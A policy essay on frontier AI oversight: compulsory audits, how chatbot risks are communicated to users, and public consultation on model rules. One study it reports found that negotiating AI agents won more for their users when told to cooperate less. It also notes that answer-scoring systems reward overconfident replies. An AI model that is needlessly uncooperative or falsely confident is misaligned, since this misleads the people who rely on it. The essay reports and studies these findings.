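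Government auditors would not need to please a client. The UK AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, and a public body can see several companies' secrets without wanting to sell any of them a service. But more government inspections may achieve little. In another experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and her colleagues increased inspections at randomly chosen plants, and average pollution hardly changed. Inspectors had already been choosing to concentrate on the plants they suspected of the worst violations, and the extra visits went mostly to plants with less serious ones. A small team of government experts would probably achieve more by following up incidents and suspicious audit reports than by repeating every company's annual audit.

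For frontier AI, the most promising approach is for the state to assign private auditors from a vetted list, pay them from a common fund and re-check a sample of their work. This needs fewer public employees than a government audit service and removes more of the auditors' conflict of interest than licensing alone, but it hasn't been tested on anything as hard to measure as a frontier model.

### The case against compulsory audits

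The fee is a weak objection to audits for companies of this size. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $600,000 audit would take 0.12 per cent of annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent. Staff time could cost more, since the engineers who can answer an auditor's questions are often the ones building the safeguards.

The cost argument is stronger for smaller competitors. A start-up that barely met the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold might have $50 million in revenue over three years, and $3 million in audit fees would take 6 per cent of that. But it would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI, and the fees would equal 0.3 per cent of that spending. It could afford the audit but might struggle to find good auditors if the largest developers had already booked them. The bill's two tiers reduce this advantage for large firms, and companies below both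 thresholds would not need an audit.

The shortage of experts is a harder problem. If a law requires audits before there are enough qualified auditors, some will be done by people who know how to audit but know little about frontier models. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by starting its verification duty a year after the first licensed IVO can take a client. It also lets IVOs subcontract specialised work, so an accounting firm could examine decision records while a technical group tried to break the safeguards. Illinois has no similar delay, so a developer that could find no competent auditor in 2028 would have to hire a weak one or break the law. But few people will train for a profession that has no customers. Illinois gave the market 18 months' notice, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers use the time to try a voluntary audit.

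Critics also worry that companies will focus on satisfying the auditor instead of reducing risk. Under New York's hiring law, for example, an audit can amount to a single ratio that changes nothing. Cooley raises a subtler risk, that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps lawyers' advice confidential. Staff who expect a court to read every document may write fewer frank ones, leaving the auditor less to find. Illinois could reduce this risk by treating companies more leniently for problems they found, recorded and fixed than for problems they hid.

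Companies' positions on audits are mixed. The six signatories of the accord have agreed to hire auditors without a law requiring it. OpenAI has gone further and endorsed the framework shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. That falls short of endorsing compulsory audits, because two of those states don't require them. A company that expects to pass an audit also gains from a mandate, because its competitors must pay for audits too.

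The federal government may settle the matter before Illinois's first audit. Levi and colleagues note that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. Since a presidential order in December 2025, the Justice Department has had a task force to litigate over state AI rules, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026). Congress could do more than the courts. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

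Developers fairly complain that 50 states could each demand a slightly different audit of the same model. So far, the three existing laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard, and Illinois will accept an equivalent federal audit in place of its own. The timing of a federal replacement matters more than the principle of having one. If Congress overrode state laws for three years from early 2027 without requiring audits itself, Illinois would lose its 2028 and 2029 audits, leaving only the voluntary pledges.

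## Telling users and the public about risks

Most people who use a chatbot will never open an audit report or a system card. They learn about its risks from a warning under the text box, the wording of its answers, the news and occasional predictions of disaster from chief executives. People should act differently in response to each of these.

| Channel | What the reader should do |
|---|---|
| Fixed notice in the product | Check important answers before acting on them |
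| Uncertainty stated in an answer | Check this answer, and spend less time checking others |
| Age notice | Decide, as a parent, whether a child should use the product and with what limits |
| Crisis message | Contact a helpline, a doctor or a trusted person |
| Notice after an incident | Repair the damage, for instance by reconsidering a decision |
| Published data on harm | Judge how big a problem is and what to ask of the company or lawmakers |
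| Executive's public warning | Decide what risks society should accept, and press for rules |

The evidence is strongest for the first two channels, where researchers can run experiments such as giving volunteers a wrong answer and counting how many accept it. Withholding a crisis message from a suicidal teenager to test whether the message works would be unethical.

### Fixed disclaimers

The usual chatbot notice is a warning that the system can make mistakes, with advice to check its answers. The notice is the same for every answer, so people can't use it to tell which ones are wrong. Someone who followed it literally would check every answer, and the chatbot would save them little time.

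Even so, such a notice can help. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) randomly assigned 400 people to four groups. Everyone answered two difficult logic questions, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Among people who had first disagreed with the advice, those without the reminder switched to it 66 per cent of the time when it was right and 56 per cent when it was wrong, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. With the reminder, the figures were 71 and 44 per cent.

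The same reminder did not significantly change how well people used advice when estimating the number of beans in a jar. Each person saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that appears under every answer.

Making a disclaimer more prominent may not make it more effective. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small survey of 52 people, found no significant difference between small, bold and top-of-page disclaimers. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the others did, so these self-reports are weak evidence.

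### Uncertainty in the answer itself

A more useful warning would appear only on doubtful answers. This is possible in principle because a model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, though users normally don't see these probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared them with estimates from 122 people, who read a model's answers and explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right.

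If you pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the model's probability is higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People's estimates are higher for the right one only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' probabilities contained information about their reliability that their explanations left out.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the answers. Longer explanations raised it without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. In cases where the wording matched the model's probability, people were considerably better at judging whether the answers were right. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because few knew the subjects well enough to improve on the model.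 The models in these experiments are now old, so the gap may be different today.

An AI system's expressions of doubt are more useful to people who can check other sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time.

| What people saw | Correct answers |
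|---|---|
| AI answers with no stated doubt | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half of them with doubt such as "There is uncertainty, but..." | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half of them with doubt such as "I'm not sure, but..." | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

The first-person wording significantly improved accuracy, while the impersonal wording had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Neither group did better than people without the AI, but the AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often. The researchers also placed the expressions of doubt at random, so a system that hedged mainly on its wrong answers might have helped more.

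*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) includes a condition in which hedges appeared on exactly those turns of a conversation that were wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while their acceptance of correct turns barely changed. Hedges on correct turns did harm because they made people think those turns were less likely to be right.

Small changes in how a model expresses confidence have large effects on whether people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent when it began "I am certain it's". A developer that trains a model to use one of these phrases therefore affects how many people will act on its answers.

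### Why models do not simply admit doubt

A model's hidden probabilities are only a rough guide to its mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calculates that if a typical model withheld its most doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent, it would also withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it would go from 75 right and 25 wrong answers to about 36 right and two wrong, with the other 62 unanswered. Few customers would pay for a model that leaves so many questions unanswered, which is a good reason to label doubtful answers instead of withholding them.

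Models' confidence also becomes less accurate when they put it into words. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that on multiple-choice questions, models' hidden probabilities matched their accuracy best, phrases such as "probably" did worse, and stated percentages did worst. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94 per cent confidence on average, however good their explanations were. It also cites evidence that models explain probabilities less often when a scenario is more severe or the user sounds anxious, which is when a clear account of the odds may matter most.

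A phrase that works in one language may mislead in another. When Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages how confident certain phrases sounded, Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the most doubtful phrases than most others did, and Japanese speakers heard less in the most confident ones. The exact differences are uncertain because the study had only seven to ten people per language, but a developer should test its warnings in each language rather than test them in English and translate them.

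More detail can also backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical answers that displayed uncertainty in different ways. Colouring individual doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often. Scoring each step of the reasoning made them check outside sources less, perhaps because the scores already felt like a check. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

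### Ranges and trust

Companies also have to communicate uncertainty about their own figures, such as a safeguard's failure rate. In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and by less than a vague statement of doubt did.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and some also read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the figure, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The small drop for the range could have been chance. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure, but by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague sentence. The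 range had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced the figure.

The fifth experiment used a live BBC News article. Among 1,531 readers, those who saw unemployment given as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure less certain but trusted it just as much. Adding only the word "estimated" made no clear difference, so a company that relies on that word alone has probably not conveyed the uncertainty to readers.

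The invented developer could therefore publish its failure rate as "1.2 per cent, and probably between 0.7 and 2.1" with little risk of losing trust. But these figures came from official statistics, and readers may be less generous to a company reporting on its own product.

### Children, crises and incidents

A disclaimer works badly for someone in crisis, who must judge the chatbot's reliability while distressed. A crisis message should give one simple action, such as calling a local helpline. Developers can also change the product so that safety depends less on users reading messages. In September 2025, OpenAI previewed stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts. It also began sending some conversations showing acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in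 crisis* (2025).

OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Parents need to know this because a teenager in trouble may well talk to a chatbot for hours.

After an incident, users need to know whether it affected them and what to do. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou et al., 2019) analysed 161 data breach notices and found that many played down the chance that the reader was affected and buried the advice in long paragraphs. After the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, a useful notice might have read: "For several days, ChatGPT was too quick to agree with people. If you asked it about medication, money or a relationship during that time, talk to someone else before you act."

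### OpenAI's figures on mental health

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental-health crisis. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company gave the results as shares of weekly users. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) put the total at more than 800 million, which gives these minimum numbers:

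| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million. Multiplying by 52 would not give a correct yearly figure, because the same person may show signs in many weeks.

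The suicide figure can sound trivial or alarming depending on how a writer presents it:

- "0.15 per cent of users" sounds negligible, and OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare".
- "One user in 667" sounds like somebody at a large school.
- "1.2 million people every week" sounds like a public-health emergency.
- "99.85 per cent of users show no signs" sounds reassuring but is misleading, because it counts everyone whom the detector missed as safe.

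The first three are equally accurate, and a fair account would give both the share and the number. TechBriefly's headline changes the meaning as well as the emphasis, because OpenAI was counting signs that users might be planning or intending suicide. A student writing an essay on *Hamlet* may "discuss suicide" with ChatGPT without showing any such signs.

To judge the figures, a reader needs four more things:

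- **Definition.** OpenAI counted users with explicit signs of planning or intent, but its figure for messages, 0.05 per cent, also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Readers can't compare the two directly.
- **Detection error.** Suppose 800,000 users really were at risk and the detector caught 80 per cent of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flagged just seven in every 10,000 other users, that would add about 560,000 people. The total would be 1.2 million, but nearly half would be false alarms, and the detector would have missed 160,000 people at risk. These rates are invented. OpenAI acknowledged that it tolerates some false positives but did not publish its error rates.
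- **Baseline.** About 5 per cent of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide during 2023, according to the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health. That is a yearly figure for one country, based on what people told a survey, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT users are better or worse off than others. A proper baseline would cover similar people over the same period. Even a higher rate among users would not prove that ChatGPT caused it, since distressed people may seek it out.
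- **Trend.** OpenAI published one estimate and warned that later ones might not be comparable. When it changes its method, it could run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks. It should also keep reporting both shares and numbers, because if the user base grew by half and the share stayed the same, 600,000 more people would be showing signs each week.

OpenAI also reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in suicide and self-harm conversations by an estimated 65 per cent. It did not give the underlying rates, so this could be a fall from 20 to 7 per cent or from 1 to 0.35 per cent. In a separate test of difficult conversations, 91 per cent of replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for this test, so the result does not mean that 9 per cent of the 1.2 million people got a bad reply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System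 Card* warns that error rates on its new mental-health tests do not represent ordinary use.

The standard is debatable, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. All these measures also cover only what the model wrote, not whether more people called a helpline or survived a crisis.

### When company leaders warn of catastrophe

In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll that July, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Leaders have also given their own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something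 goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Critics say such warnings are marketing, because a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and investors may find that attractive. They also say the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and false information. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives" about extinction unconstructive. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee also thought fears of apocalypse were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe.

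The main reply is that silence would be worse. If Amodei believes there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and keeps quiet, he is doing roughly what the tobacco companies did. People with nothing to sell also share the worry. In a 2023 survey of researchers, also cited in *An International Agreement*, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Warnings may also lead to action. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits the warnings made in 2023 with prompting governments to set up AI safety institutes, although the sudden success of ChatGPT probably helped too.

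Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which worried people more than catastrophe did throughout. In one study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with a larger group.

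This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time, or newspapers, which have limited space. The warnings may also do little to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and argue that job losses, damaged relationships and mental health move the public more than extinction does. Several of the researchers work for campaign groups, so they know the problem well but also have a stake in the answer.

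A warning can be good marketing and still be true. A better test is whether it is specific and whether the speaker gives something up because of it. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, as quoted, has no time limit and no clear definition of "catastrophically wrong", so nobody could check it. His announcement in November 2026 that Anthropic would pause general release of new advanced models is more convincing, because it could reduce the company's sales. Executives who warn of catastrophe should explain what they expect to happen, by when and on what evidence, and what result would make their own company stop.

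### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Honest information sometimes lowers trust, and the drop can be appropriate. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw "I'm not sure, but..." were less keen to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without it), yet they got about nine percentage points more answers right. This gives developers a conflict of interest, because the phrase that protects users also makes the product less appealing. A developer that judged the wording by customer satisfaction might have removed it. Training can add to the problem because, as Terranova and colleagues note, the systems that score a model's answers tend to give confident ones higher scores.

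Other losses of trust are a sign of poor communication. The vague sentence about unemployment made people doubt a figure that was fairly precise. Similarly, when Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words in red, people judged the advice to be less accurate and less helpful but did not use it significantly better.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that we should aim for more trust in the trustworthy, not more trust in general. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right. One user accepts all 100 and acts on 20 mistakes. Another accepts 75 of the right answers and four of the wrong ones, and checks the other 21. The first user would score higher in a survey of trust, but the second uses the chatbot far better.

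Developers could test a new warning against the old one before making the change. They would show volunteers a mix of right and wrong answers with each wording, and publish how often people accepted the wrong answers and rejected the right ones.

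## Consulting the people affected

Testing a warning on volunteers tells a developer whether people understand it, but doesn't let the volunteers express any views they have on the product itself, such as whether it should write political adverts or flirt with adults. Stakeholder engagement can give them some influence over such decisions. So far, AI companies have mostly asked people how a chatbot should behave and made the bigger decisions without them.

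### Arnstein's ladder

The usual scale for judging engagement comes from American anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power people had over the result.

| Rungs | What participants can do | Possible example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Manipulation, 2 Therapy | Nothing; the organiser wants to "educate" or "cure" them | A committee that lends its members' names to a launch |
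| 3 Informing | Hear about the decision | A warning on a chat screen |
| 4 Consultation | Give their opinion | A survey about how a model should answer |
| 5 Placation | Advise, while the organiser decides | An expert council |
| 6 Partnership | Negotiate | A launch that needs both sides' agreement |
| 7 Delegated power, 8 Citizen control | Hold most of the votes, or run the programme | A users' board that sets the rules for a product |

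Arnstein thought consultation could be a legitimate step, but called it a "sham" when nothing guaranteed that officials would take the answers into account. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic and other parts of a proposal that officials had already written. In Denver, planners thought poor residents needed lessons in shopping wisely because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their cheques. The two sides then agreed to replace the lessons with new sources of credit.

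Both cities consulted people, but Denver's planners learned something and changed the plan. The rung alone therefore doesn't show whether engagement was worthwhile. An outsider can find out more by asking:

- Who took part, and who chose them?
- What question did the organiser ask?
- Had the organiser already made the decision?
- What changed, and what reasons did the organiser give for rejecting the rest?

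Suppose the developer in the hypothetical weapons test must decide how strict to make its biology filter. Before choosing a setting, it asks 60 teachers and researchers, picked by their professional associations, which harmless questions the filter blocks. They list 14 kinds. The developer unblocks 11 and publishes its reasons for still blocking the other three. An outsider could answer all four questions about this exercise, but could answer almost none of them if the developer had written only that it "engaged with the biology community".

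Giving the public more power over a decision is not always better. A public vote would be a poor way to establish whether the filter fails 1.2 per cent of the time, because that is a matter of measurement. The public has a much stronger claim to a say in whether the limit should be 0.5 per cent.

### Public input into a model's rules

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. In 2023, it worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to see what principles the public would choose. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, could vote on proposed principles or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

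They did this on Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements but cannot reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that every group supports. It works out the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together. Suppose it has found one group of 600 people and another of 400:

| Invented statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall | Polis score |
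|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should never joke about religion" | 570 (95%) | 120 (30%) | 69% | 0.95 × 0.30 ≈ 0.29 |
| "The AI should name its sources" | 390 (65%) | 260 (65%) | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42 |

A simple majority count would rank the religion rule first. Polis ranks the rule about sources higher because it multiplies the groups' scores, so a low score from one group pulls down a statement's result. The software also adds one imaginary "agree" and one imaginary "disagree" to each group's count, so a statement that only two people in a group have seen, and both agreed with, gets 3/4 from that group instead of 1.

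This method protects a minority only if the software detects it as a group. The 30 people in Group A who opposed the religion rule might all belong to the same small faith, and the score would not show their objection. The method also favours uncontroversial rules. Anthropic's participants split over whether AI should put individual liberty or the common good first, so neither position entered the public list.

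The public's final list had 75 principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), about half of it overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, and wrote more rules encouraging good behaviour than banning bad behaviour. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained a model on each list. The two models did equally well on tests of ability, but the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. The experiment compared only one list of each kind, so it cannot show that public rules generally produce fairer models. In March 2024, Anthropic announced that it had added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial Claude models.

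OpenAI asked narrower questions. Its Model Spec is a long public document on how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Without reading the Spec, each person reviewed five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers based on its interpretation of the Spec.

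People agreed with the ranking model about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff and models turned the disagreements into proposals for internal review. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. Some of the agreement could come from that training rather than from the written rules.

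OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, describes what happened to three proposals. OpenAI clarified that models may write political material for a broad audience, regardless of the politician or party it concerns. It refused to allow more tailored political messages, which many participants supported, because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. Publishing the refusals makes this one of the better consultations by an AI company. The main gap is that OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals and ask whether these matched what they had meant.

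In January 2026, OpenAI released more of what participants had written. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts, along with a shorter list that kept up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. They acknowledge that the short list often favours the dominant views among participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted Islamic context in the answer and another wanted no religious commentary, but the short list includes neither request. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

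### Deliberative forums

A survey records what people think when they are asked. In a deliberative forum, participants read about the subject, discuss it in small groups and question experts, and the organisers compare their opinions before and after.

Meta has paid for several such consultations. In October 2023, it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to discuss how AI chatbots should behave, including whether they should seem human and use past conversations to personalise their answers. Most participants accepted both, provided that the chatbot told users. Participants' views of AI also became more favourable during the event. This may reflect better understanding, but Meta benefits from such a change, so outsiders need to see who wrote the reading material and chose the experts. Meta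 said the results were informing its work on AI, but this is too general for anyone to trace their effect on a product.

Forums are expensive and can cover only a few questions, so researchers at Google DeepMind have tried using AI agents to stand in for people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods with 746 people, who helped divide an AI safety budget. In the first, participants joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed participants and then argued on their behalf. In the third, participants gave their views to a single AI model, which wrote the policy alone.

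Most people preferred to take part themselves. The agents did better than the single model, closing 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between it and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

Whether the agents really were fair is less certain. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, people got a budget closer to what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages or cooperate less. It also helped if the agent spoke later, or was Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four competing models. Someone who didn't know to give their agent those instructions would lose influence without noticing.

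### Expert councils

OpenAI formed a council of eight researchers in October 2025 to advise it on users' mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the company had already consulted many of them informally while developing parental controls. It also states the limit of their role: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." This arrangement is placation on Arnstein's ladder, although the members are specialists and not the people most likely to be harmed.

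The same month, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, saying that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by The Decoder. OpenAI's age-estimation software mistook minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have given about 12 million minors access to erotica.

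By March, OpenAI had postponed the launch indefinitely, while insisting that the feature was still coming. The council may have influenced the delay, but the error rate alone was reason enough. The council's advice also conflicted with OpenAI's 2025 survey, in which a large share of participants had supported erotica for consenting adults. Both groups could be right, because the participants had judged sample answers without considering children's safety, while the council was reacting to a real product with a faulty age check. A company that consults several groups should explain how it weighed their advice, because otherwise it can cite only the group that agrees with it.

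### Asking affected groups before launch

People who depend on a product can notice problems that a random sample or a panel of experts would miss. Before OpenAI released its image-reading model GPT-4V in 2023, it worked with Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested an AI version of the app from March to August, and the group had grown to 16,000 by September, according to OpenAI's system card for the model.

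Many testers wanted to know what people looked like, including themselves in photographs. OpenAI had restricted descriptions of people to protect privacy, and the testers showed that this safeguard withheld information they wanted. The company began work on a way to describe faces without identifying anyone. The model also still made mistakes in the tests, so Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on it for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street.

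This consultation was useful because it took place before launch and involved people with a specific need. It would be harder to repeat for a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer cannot list everyone the chatbot will affect. The developer could still start with the groups it found to be most at risk in its own tests, such as teenagers in distress or people with psychosis.

### The European code of practice

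Governments can also run the consultation and invite companies to join. The European Commission's AI Office did this for the code of practice that now guides developers' model reports and incident reporting. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, joined the opening meeting in September 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups and published drafts in November, December and March. Participants sent written comments and attended online meetings. The final code appeared in July 2025.

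The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that companies building the models had much better access. The chairs held separate workshops with these companies, while other participants often had to submit short questions through an online tool and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Participants also had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, which is much harder for a charity with one person working on AI than for a company with a legal department. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest.

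The AI Act lets the AI Office invite developers "to participate" in drawing up codes, while campaigners and academics "may support the process". There is a practical case for extra meetings with companies, because they know whether a proposed test is feasible and will have to carry it out. But the chairs could have published minutes of the workshops so that others could respond to what the companies said.

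Campaigners wanted developers to be required to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. Early drafts included it among the main risks that developers had to assess, but the third draft made it optional. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which are serious enough to assess fully. It is hard to tell how much the workshops contributed to this outcome, since many safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on catastrophic risks. Companies could also decline to sign the code, as Meta did.

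### Criticisms and replies

Critics have long objected that participation is unpaid work. Arnstein describes a woman who complained that the surveyor earned $3 an hour while her own washing went undone. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues argue that AI companies likewise benefit from labour that they neither recognise nor pay for. The remedy is to pay participants, which is cheap at this scale. Paying 1,000 people $30 an hour for two hours would cost $60,000, a fifth of the lowest estimate for a basic audit. Paying members of a standing council is more awkward, because they may hesitate to criticise a company that pays them regularly.

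The organiser also chooses the participants. A representative sample prevents a company from consulting only people who already favour it, but it can still include few of the people with most at stake. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten people with a condition that affects 1 per cent of the population. Organisers can recruit extra members of such groups and report their answers separately.

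A more serious criticism is that companies consult people on minor questions. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers asked for playgrounds, not knowing that free health insurance was an option. OpenAI and Meta asked how a chatbot should answer, but not whether to build a more powerful one or how quickly. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials settle those questions in private. Austin cites polls in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

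Companies can reply that poll respondents can choose a pause without considering what they would lose. That is a reason for better deliberation. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both developers and governments. Its independence would let it choose its own questions, but it could not make anyone follow its answers unless governments or companies had agreed to in advance.

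A company can also use consultation as cover for decisions it has already made. In *Going Public* (2023), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people who worked on participation at commercial AI labs and found that the labs had little incentive to take it seriously. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that leading developers have explored democratic input but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it. But even a weak process can constrain a company, as when the unanimous objection of a council OpenAI had appointed became news.

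### Whether participation improves systems

The clearest evidence comes from a small project outside the AI industry. A food charity in Pittsburgh had to decide which organisation should receive each donation, balancing need against the distance volunteers would drive. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues helped donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each build a simple model of how they would choose. When a donation arrived, all the models ranked the possible recipients, and the software combined the rankings. The researchers found the process made both the procedure and the distribution of food fairer. It also revealed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding.

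The charity had only one decision to automate and could identify everyone involved, whereas a frontier developer has neither advantage. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which compares this project with others, argues that participation needs money and skilled staff, and that cities should involve people when commissioning an AI system instead of waiting for feedback after deployment.

The Pittsburgh participants also had good reason to trust the result, because each had built the model that voted on their behalf and could check whether it ranked recipients as they would have. Someone who ranks four chatbot answers in a survey can't check how the company used those rankings unless it later reports this.
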